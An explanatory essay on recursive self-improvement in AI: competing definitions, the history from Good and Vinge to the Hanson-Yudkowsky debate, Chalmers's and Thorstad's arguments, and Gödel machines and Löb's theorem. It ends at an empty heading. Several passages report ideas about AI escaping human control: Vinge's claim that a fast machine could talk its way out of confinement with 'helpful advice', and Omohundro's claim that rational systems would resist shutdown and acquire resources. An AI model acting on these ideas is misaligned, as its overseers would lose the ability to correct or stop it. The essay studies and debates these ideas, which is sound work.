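# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it means, where the idea came from, and what it implies for risk and oversight

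## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system makes improvements that increase its own or its successors' ability to make further improvements. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes it as a chain in which an AI designs and creates a better AI, which then does the same. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines. It stayed abstract for decades, but Conitzer thinks it has become plausible because current systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently over long periods. AI companies have begun to pursue it.

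People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some mean a single program that edits its own code. Others mean an AI that builds its replacement with no human help, or a company whose staff work faster and faster because of the models they make. Someone can believe that such a company is already speeding up and still doubt that an AI will ever build its replacement alone. To tell these claims apart, it helps to know how developers make a model.

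### How developers make a model, and what an AI can change in it

A present-day AI model is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The network's layout is called its architecture. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which has a mechanism called attention that helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of its input.

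The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of AI development. Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, the main training run, the network processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which takes weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They test the model between rounds and stop when the results meet their specifications. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

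After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. To turn the model into an agent, developers surround it with software that lets it plan, remember, run code and search the web, and that calls it repeatedly until it finishes a task. This software is called scaffolding, or a harness.

AI already helps change all of these parts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists existing examples that include AI-assisted chip design and automated searches for network architectures and training settings. Models also write training examples for other models and grade their answers. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) adds agents that write low-level programs for graphics chips and agents that design harnesses.

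The harness is the easiest part for an agent to change, since it is ordinary text and code that the agent can open and edit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls editing the harness the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. The weights are harder to change. They contain no hand-written instructions to correct, so in practice an AI alters them by preparing data or rewards and running more training, which takes a great deal of hardware for a leading model.

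Much of this work makes models better or cheaper without making the research process more efficient. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* says that RSI, by contrast, "points the research process at itself".

### Three definitions in use

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes 28 publications on self-improving AI and related ideas, and observes that nobody else adopted most of their terms. "Recursive self-improvement" did catch on, but people use it with several meanings.

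In an early sense of the term, recursive self-improvement means a program rewriting itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, wrote in 2007 of a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding and self-modification. The same year, Stephen Omohundro described a system that understands its own behaviour and modifies itself to improve. This sense covers an agent that edits its own harness, but not an AI that designs a new model from scratch without changing its own files, although the second case is closer to how AI companies produce new models. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both as recursive self-improvement.

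Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), use the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They write that the company, which makes the Claude models, is "not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Their definition describes full RSI, in which no human contributes to the research, so it excludes a project in which agents design every experiment but a person chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic has already run such a project. The definition also requires only one successor, whereas Conitzer's chain requires that successor to build a better system in turn.

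"Without humans" also covers a range of cases. Ajeya Cotra, whose terms Cunningham quotes, uses "adequacy" for when machines can barely produce output in a field without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up. An AI that had reached only adequacy could build its successor alone, but it might take far longer than a mixed team. This would satisfy Favaro and Clark's definition, though there would be little reason to work that way.

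In the newsletter issue *Import AI 460*, Clark (2026) calls the autonomous successor the "maximalist" version of RSI and also describes a looser, "prosaic" version, which is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the AI laboratories themselves. Clark thinks the prosaic version has started at Anthropic, but describes the company data behind that view as suggestive and not conclusive. This version is partial RSI, because AI speeds up the human-led work of making better AI, and each new model speeds it up more. The definition includes the engineers, managers and computers around the model. A tool that doubles everyone's output once makes the laboratory faster, but it starts a compounding loop only if the models that people build with it help them more than the tool did.

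Genewein and colleagues use an even broader definition. It includes better code and designs, data that one generation of AI produces and the next learns from, and gains from specialisation within groups of agents. By this definition, even AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, counts because it improved using its own data, although its design stayed the same.

### Four questions to ask of any case

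These definitions differ over what has to change and over how much people may still do. Four questions bring the differences into the open:

1. Does the AI make the change?
2. Does the change last?
3. Does it make the next change easier?
4. What do humans still supply?

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) includes something close to the first three in its definition of RSI: the AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system in later work and improvement.

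The answer to the fourth question is a matter of degree, and Chen and colleagues offer a scale for one part of it, human review. At one end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, an automatic signal such as a test suite evaluates the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. At the far end, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers in the survey fall in the middle. People also choose the problem and pay for the chips, so a loop that runs without review may still depend on them.

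### Changing the work and changing the improver

Several groups in 2026 tried to define exactly when repeated improvement becomes recursive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three categories. Local improvement disappears at the end of an episode, persistent system adaptation carries over into later work, and recursive development modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. The paper adds that a system can score high on persistence and low on autonomy, or the reverse, so the categories are not levels of intelligence.

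*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which separates an agent's way of doing tasks (*h*), the choices that govern how it learns (*B*), and the procedure that revises those choices (*U*). In each cycle, the agent uses *B* and new experience to update *h*. It then uses *U* and feedback to revise *B*, and may also revise *U* itself for the next cycle. Ordinary machine learning changes *h* and leaves *B* to the human designer. Meta-learning and AutoML, which automate choices about learning, change *B* but keep *U* fixed. Under this definition, a system is recursive only if it revises *U* and then uses the revised version.

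Their example is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches, or small corrections to software, without testing them. It could remind itself to run the tests this once. It could save that instruction permanently. It could change the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, so that later versions train on more cases of missed tests. Or it could replace the procedure it uses to revise such rules. Instead of adjusting one rule directly from a count of failures, it would search over several candidate rules and keep whichever trains the best agent.

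| What the agent changes | Category in Gong and colleagues | RSI for Pu and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Its conduct on the current patch | Local improvement | No |
| Its standing instructions | Persistent system adaptation | No |
| The rule for choosing training examples | Recursive development, on a plain reading | No |
| The procedure for revising such rules | Recursive development | Yes |

The two schemes differ on whether changing the training rule counts as recursive self-improvement. It seems to count for Gong and colleagues because the rule shapes how later versions learn, but the agent still finds new rules in the same way. Roman Yampolskiy's distinction, as *ReSI* (2026) reports it, points towards the stricter reading. He separates self-modification and self-improvement within a fixed algorithm from recursive self-improvement, which requires each new version to be better at optimising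 the versions after it.

This becomes more relevant to AI companies when the AI is itself the researcher. A model that plans and runs the experiments for the next model is a large part of *U*, so any training that makes it a better researcher changes the improver, even if no one set out to redesign a procedure. But Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a gain in an agent's capabilities does not necessarily raise its ability to produce further gains. For example, a model might become much better at contract law without getting any better at designing a training run.

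Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish systems by whether the standard of success stays fixed. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and no external standard stays fixed. The rules of a game, a program that runs code, or a laboratory experiment can each provide a check on correctness from outside the model. The fourth version of the coding agent fits neither category well, because it replaces its own machinery while the external acceptance criteria stay the same. This combination is useful to anyone looking for evidence of RSI, since a fixed standard makes it possible to distinguish progress from a weakening of the criteria.

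### Why a loop need not explode

RSI is separate from an intelligence explosion, the hypothesised outcome in which the loop accelerates and AI soon far exceeds human ability, though writers often mention the two together. Simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose three laboratories each start with an AI whose research capability is 100 on some scale, and each improves its AI round by round.

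| Laboratory | Gains in the first three rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 130 | 200 |
| B | 10, 11, 12.1 | 133.1 | 259 |
| C | 10, 5, 2.5 | 117.5 | just under 120 |

In laboratory A, the same engineers use the same tools every time. The AI gets better, but its improvement doesn't help with the next round, so there is no recursion. In laboratory B, the AI does the work, and each gain equals a tenth of its current capability, so the gains compound. In laboratory C, the AI also does the work and benefits from each improvement, so the loop is recursive, but the remaining problems get harder so quickly that each gain is half the one before. The gains add up to 20, and capability levels off near 120.

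B and C differ in the ratio of each gain to the last, which is 1.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. When the ratio is constant and below 1, the total gain is the first gain divided by one minus the ratio. A ratio of 0.9 would carry the AI to 200 before it levelled off, so shrinking gains can still add up to a large improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops a related formal measure, a "recursive reproduction number", which exceeds 1 when an improvement in research capability raises productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. On that model, the turning point depends on this balance, not on a particular level of intelligence.

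Even laboratory B's growth is not obviously explosive. At 10% a round, capability doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes less than two months if each round lasts a week, but more than seven years if each lasts a year, which is slower than many industries have managed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows that RSI might produce important but less than explosive growth. Genewein and colleagues think the process could fizzle out fairly quickly, either because evaluation methods fail to keep up or because the resources it needs grow too fast.

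The example also shows that a series of gains reveals little by itself. After three rounds, A and B stand at 130 and 133, a difference that real measurements could easily miss. Laboratory B's figures could just as well come from a company that hires more people and buys more chips every year. Laboratory C's second gain of 5 might have been 3 without the first improvement, in which case the loop works but rising difficulty outweighs its effect. So the third question has to be whether a change makes the next one easier than it would otherwise have been. Answering it requires running the next round twice on equal budgets, once with the new improver and once with the old. Pu and colleagues recommend paired tests of this sort. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that existing evaluations measure parts of the feedback loop but do not yet identify this causal effect.

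### The dispute over the word "self"

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Something has to generate the signal that separates better from worse, and something has to change that signal. Salvaggio doubts that current models can do this well enough, and compares a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. This is a fair objection to loose claims that machines improve themselves. By Anthropic's account, people there still choose the goals and review much of the code, and experiments still take computing time, so the system that improves is the company as a whole, including its model.

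Genewein and colleagues anticipate part of this complaint in a footnote. They use "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process of improvement refers back to itself, and one could just as well call it recursive auto-improvement. Under this definition, the AI doesn't need an identity or a wish to improve, and the loop can run through several models, or through models and people.

Whether something counts as RSI also depends on where the system ends, which is the stronger part of Salvaggio's question. Very little today improves itself if the system is a single model, but if it is the whole computer industry, RSI is decades old, because engineers have long used computers to design better ones. Anyone who claims that RSI has begun therefore needs to say what the system includes and what people supply from outside it. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which AI does most of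 the development work while humans still set research directions and judge results. If the gains compound, Anthropic as a whole would be recursively improving itself, but Claude alone would not yet be doing so, because it would still depend on those people.

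## How the idea arose and how it was disputed

In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, traces the more specific idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 paper by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the Second World War. Good returned to the idea several times, and his best-known version dates from 1965.

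### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how the process might start. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would probably cost many times as much, and one with the infant Newton's would cost a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively from there, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

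Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. The argument itself takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
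4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first round of improvement follows quite easily. If the machine is a better designer than any person, it can design something better than the best machine people can design, and so better than itself. But for the process to repeat, each new machine must also be a better designer than the one before, and for it to become an intelligence explosion, the gains must not shrink too quickly. Good's argument has no premise about the size of the gains, so they could dwindle, as in the earlier example of a laboratory whose AI levelled off near 120.

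The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual way of making people was easier. Good's reply, quoted by Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, was that if such a machine could be built, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. But in a note to the 1962 chapter, Good had also wondered whether a brain above a certain size would face problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large.

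Writers who quote the 1965 passage often leave out the condition about control, which suggests that Good did not expect people to work out how to control the machine by themselves. In 1962 he had wanted a single machine under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He later became more pessimistic. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of the 1965 paper should have been "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

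### Vinge, seed AI and the motive to improve

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that Good had foreseen runaway self-improvement but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He used "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the world stop working.

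Vinge expected the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as quickly as natural selection works, while people can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a comparable leap, and would then create still more intelligent machines in even less time. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the steady improvement of hardware. If he was wrong, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

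Vinge doubted that anyone could confine such a machine. He argued that if it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, it could, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also argued that strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable, so competition would favour versions without them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible, and founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring it about. He proposed to get there with a seed AI, which would modify itself. It could start out much weaker than Good's machine, which had to surpass every human before the process of improvement began. Yudkowsky's 2007 chapter defining seed AI is the earliest publication Cunningham quotes for the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In it, however, he expected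 true recursive self-improvement only after the AI had acquired considerable understanding and general intelligence.

A machine that can improve itself might still not do so. Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Stephen Omohundro gave a more general answer in a 2007 talk that Cunningham quotes. He said that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. A program whose only goal was to win at chess, for example, would adopt a better search algorithm if it could, because it would then win more games.

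This reasoning applies only to systems that choose actions by how those actions affect a goal, and only to changes that keep the goal intact. The chess program would have no reason to build a cleverer successor that preferred draughts. Omohundro went further in 2008, writing that without special precautions such systems would resist being turned off and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* criticises this as a categorical claim about every AI, however well designed. But Omohundro's phrase "without special precautions" leaves more room for good design than the criticism allows.

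### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI could improve so quickly that a single project would overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky thought this sudden rise, which they called "foom", was likely, while Hanson expected slower gains spread over many firms that trade with and copy one another.

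Hanson began by pointing out that people use ordinary tools to improve other tools, and that these improvements can form loops, so a kind of recursion is already common in the economy. Most bursts of mutual improvement run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company called UberTool, which keeps a set of mutually improving tools to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

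The closest real case to recursive self-improvement that Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

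Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead tends to be larger when a design depends on a few crucial choices, or when one win makes the next more likely. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on other firms make it smaller. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its further work. He thought recursivity and the cumulative advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood "recursivity", and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

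Hypertext helped Engelbart's engineers, but they still had to do the thinking with the same brains. An AI that does the research itself can produce a better researcher. Engelbart's failure is therefore fairly good evidence about AI that assists people, but weaker evidence about AI that replaces them.

Later attempts to judge the debate have run into the same difficulty. In 2017 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, supported Yudkowsky's side. Neither side foresaw the route to today's systems very well. Hanson titled one chapter "I Heart Cyc", after a project to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand, but the leading systems turned out to be neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. According to an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many of these arguments developed, self-improvement would be harder for neural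 networks than for a seed AI, because nobody designed them for it. This was partly right, since an AI cannot edit a network's weights as if they were ordinary code, but these networks now write much of the software for AI research.

Hanson has been more accurate about who gets ahead, since several large companies build comparable models and copy one another's methods. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens once AI can do the work of improving itself. AI has not reached that stage, so events so far cannot refute him.

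### Chalmers's version and its missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to put the argument in a form that would show opponents exactly what they had to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for those more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for those at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

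1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that no "defeaters" stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Examples of defeaters are a disaster, a lack of motivation or active prevention.

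Chalmers supports the first step by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, and that people might one day emulate a brain. To get from AI to AI+, he relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He thinks that machine learning is probably extendible but that brain emulation may not be, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent.

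The step from AI+ to AI++ repeats Good's argument, but Chalmers adds the premise about gains that Good left out. This premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A hundredfold increase in intelligence would take 49 generations if each AI designed a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and seven if each successor were twice as intelligent.

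The thesis might fail if intelligence has an upper limit near the human level, if each gain is smaller than the last, or if intelligence is a poor predictor of the ability to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers answers this last worry by dropping the word "intelligence". The argument requires only some capacity, *G*, that rises along with the ability to create systems with more *G*. He gives programming ability as an example. This version suits current AI better than the original, since a model could be very good at AI research and mediocre at other things. Chalmers leaves open how far those other abilities would rise with *G*.

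Chalmers has less of an answer to the problem of shrinking gains, which he calls perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He thinks a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, because small differences in design ability between people seem to have large effects. Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers also argues that a modest gain in intelligence would matter more if it came with a large gain in speed. In 1996 Yudkowsky had imagined AI designers that took two years to double the speed of their own hardware, then one year, then six months. Without physical limits, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

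Chalmers later replied to 26 published commentaries, and was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis.

### Effort and resistance

By 2013, Yudkowsky was treating recursive self-improvement as an economic problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report from that year, he asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI's thinking can produce better algorithms or more computing power, which allow more or better thinking. Whether this process accelerates depends on how much each round of investment yields, which Yudkowsky regarded as an open problem.

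Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a simple formula for the same relationship, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out:

**Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the design effort put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If the AI does most of the design work, its effort may be roughly proportional to its intelligence, *I*. The outcome then depends on how recalcitrance changes as *I* rises.

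| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | Proportional to *I*² | Reaches infinity in a finite time |
| Stays constant | Proportional to *I* | Grows exponentially |
| Rises as *I* | Constant | Grows by equal steps |
| Rises as *I*² | Proportional to 1/*I* | Keeps growing, but ever more slowly |

These cases cast doubt on one of Yudkowsky's arguments for a sudden rise. In a passage quoted on LessWrong, he says that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up", because a gradual rise would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. But in the bottom two rows, and in every case between them, intelligence keeps growing without exploding. Exponential growth can also be gradual. Thorstad points out that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

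Bostrom's fastest scenario assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls as the system improves. He drew on Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity. If capacity doubles every 18 months while people apply constant effort, each doubling adds more capacity than the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling. Once the AI adds its own effort, growth becomes faster than exponential. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

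### Thorstad's objections and some replies

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks Bostrom misread the history. Effort did not stay constant. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more labour and capital. Intelligence also did not double whenever hardware did. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

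He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, because rapid growth often slows. For example, a 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and the rest take longer to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, since the difficulty lies in what is left to discover. Bottlenecks could slow them further. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. Physical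 limits also apply. Transistors, for example, are approaching the size of atoms. Exponential growth in computing power has also brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and similar tasks.

He also rejects the comparison between Turing and an average person because it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He argues that it also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers.

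These objections make it hard to defend Good's "unquestionably", but several of them have replies. Falling research productivity does not stop progress if effort grows fast enough, as the history of chips shows. Chip companies had to hire the extra researchers, whereas recursive self-improvement might supply them automatically. Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors, whose 2026 paper Cunningham quotes, conclude that growth becomes explosive if feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Thorstad acknowledges that some earlier arguments for the singularity also allow for falling productivity.

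Chalmers had anticipated part of the objection about sustained growth. The proportionality thesis has to hold for only one type of AI, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. That is a weaker assumption than requiring it to hold for every system forever, but 49 generations of steady 10% gains would still be a lot to expect from a research field in which the easy ideas run out.

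The chess and Go results depend on the choice of scale. In the Elo system, gaining 400 points improves a player's odds against a fixed opponent about tenfold, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that his argument could work on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it, and there is no agreement on which to use.

The bottleneck objection is the hardest to answer by argument alone. Making AI research ten times faster would be an enormous change, but the acceleration would stop there if some step, such as running experiments, could not go any faster. Thorstad concedes that falling productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, so his case is compatible with AI speeding up AI research for a while.

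### From one program to a laboratory

Over the same period, the works Cunningham quotes show the meaning of recursive self-improvement shifting from a program improving itself towards a company or an economy automating research. In 2014 Bostrom still described an early AI designing an improved version of itself. In 2018 Paul Christiano contrasted a breakthrough in a small group with continuous acceleration across a large firm or the wider economy. His test for the gradual case was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. By 2021 Holden Karnofsky was writing about one or more systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science. Eth and Davidson's 2025 definition is about AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company.

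A loop of this kind can start without an ultraintelligent machine, or even a program that understands its own code. Chalmers had accepted that a system well below human level might begin the process. He cited the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself, but knew of no practical example. In a laboratory, people can do the work that the models cannot. They also provide the motive for improvement, so the loop does not depend on Omohundro's claim that a rational machine would want to improve itself. That claim becomes more important if people leave the AI to decide what to improve.

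Good's central point still applies. Designing AI is intellectual work, so AI that gets better at such work may also get better at designing AI. The proportionality thesis also still applies, with skill at AI research in place of intelligence, and whether the gains shrink is still disputed. Hanson's comparison with Engelbart fits a laboratory of engineers who use AI better than it fits the seed AI he was arguing against. The problem of control is different, because Good imagined people asking a machine how to keep it under control, while in a laboratory that automates its research, the people responsible for control are also trying to speed up the process.

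## What proofs show about self-modifying systems

Good's argument gives no way to check that each new machine is better than the last. A program that rewrites itself could check by proving that each change will help before making it. Computer scientists have worked out what such a program could guarantee, and some have tried to prove that certain kinds of self-improvement cannot work.

### The Gödel machine

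The Gödel machine, which Chalmers cited as a theoretical example, follows this rule. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gives it two initial programs that run side by side. A problem solver does the ordinary work, such as steering a robot, and can be any existing learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for proofs about the machine itself, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the resources each operation uses, what the designers know about the environment, and the machine's initial code. The axioms also define a utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

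The machine then changes itself as follows:

1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would rewrite some or all of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running this program at a particular time would give higher utility than keeping the present code and searching further.
3. If it finds a proof in time, the machine runs the candidate. Otherwise the code stays as it is.

The statement to prove, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem, is therefore:

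**utility(rewrite now) > utility(keep the present code and go on searching)**

The proof searcher is part of the code, so a rewrite can improve the searcher too. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the brief interruption, even if nobody can calculate either utility exactly. Improving the searcher would count as recursive self-improvement even under Pu and colleagues' strict definition, because the machine revises its own procedure for making revisions. Humans supply the hardware, the starting code, the axioms and the goal. The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one.

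Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is "globally optimal" in the sense that waiting for a better one would not have higher expected utility. The target theorem compares making the rewrite now with continuing to search, including every alternative the searcher might find later. If waiting had higher expected utility, the theorem would be false, and a machine with sound axioms could not prove it.

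The result is relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and initial searcher, so it does not make the machine the best possible program. The machine may never find a useful proof, in which case it would run its starting code throughout its lifetime without violating the theorem. If the axioms described the world wrongly, it could also prove that a harmful rewrite was beneficial.

### Why nobody has built a full one

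Part of the difficulty is how long the search can take. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, dividing its time among them according to a probability that falls with their length. Finding a proof can therefore take roughly 1/*P* times as long as running the right program alone, where *P* is that program's probability. If the program has 100 instructions, each chosen from only two options, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The machine can speed up its searcher, but only after finding a proof that allows it to.

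Automated provers are far stronger now than in 2003, but they still need axioms to reason from. To adopt a new training method for a neural network, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need premises from which it could prove that the method leads to more reward. AI researchers mostly learn which methods work by trying them. A Gödel machine can also run experiments and use the results as premises, but it would still have to prove what those results imply about its future reward.

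Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds a limit that faster hardware cannot remove. Any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some helpful rewrites because it cannot prove that they help. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. He is right about proof, but people often adopt a change without one because it worked when they tried it.

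### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A further problem arises when the successor also acts on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design for such an agent fails.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post on a discussion forum, presents a toy problem. A program *X* is asked one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program, *Y*, as its successor. *X* is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those programs accept, and so on.

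Suppose *X* always answers yes to chocolate and accepts *Y* only if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves that *Y* is a winner. This looks safe. But to accept an exact copy of itself, *X* needs a proof that *X* is a winner, and therefore that everything it accepts is a winner. Since *X* accepts whatever Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner, Peano arithmetic would have to prove the following for every program *Y*:

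**If Peano arithmetic proves that *Y* is a winner, then *Y* is a winner.**

Löb's theorem rules this out. If such a system proves "if this system proves *S*, then *S* is true", it also proves *S*. If Peano arithmetic proved the sentence in bold for a program *Y* that refuses chocolate, it would therefore also prove that *Y* is a winner. But it can prove that this *Y* is a loser by working through what the program does. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence for every *Y*, and *X* rejects its own copy, even though the copy would be a winner.

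*X* can still accept simpler successors. It would accept a program that takes chocolate and rejects every successor, because Peano arithmetic can prove that this program wins. The chain of successors would then end with that program.

The Gödel machine has a related problem. Schmidhuber points out that a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects. But the most direct way to justify those later rewrites is to argue that they will be beneficial because the successor will have proved that they are. Löb's theorem blocks that argument if the successor uses the same axioms. The machine may still be able to prove that some rewrites, such as a faster subroutine, are beneficial without using that argument.

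### Ways round the obstacle

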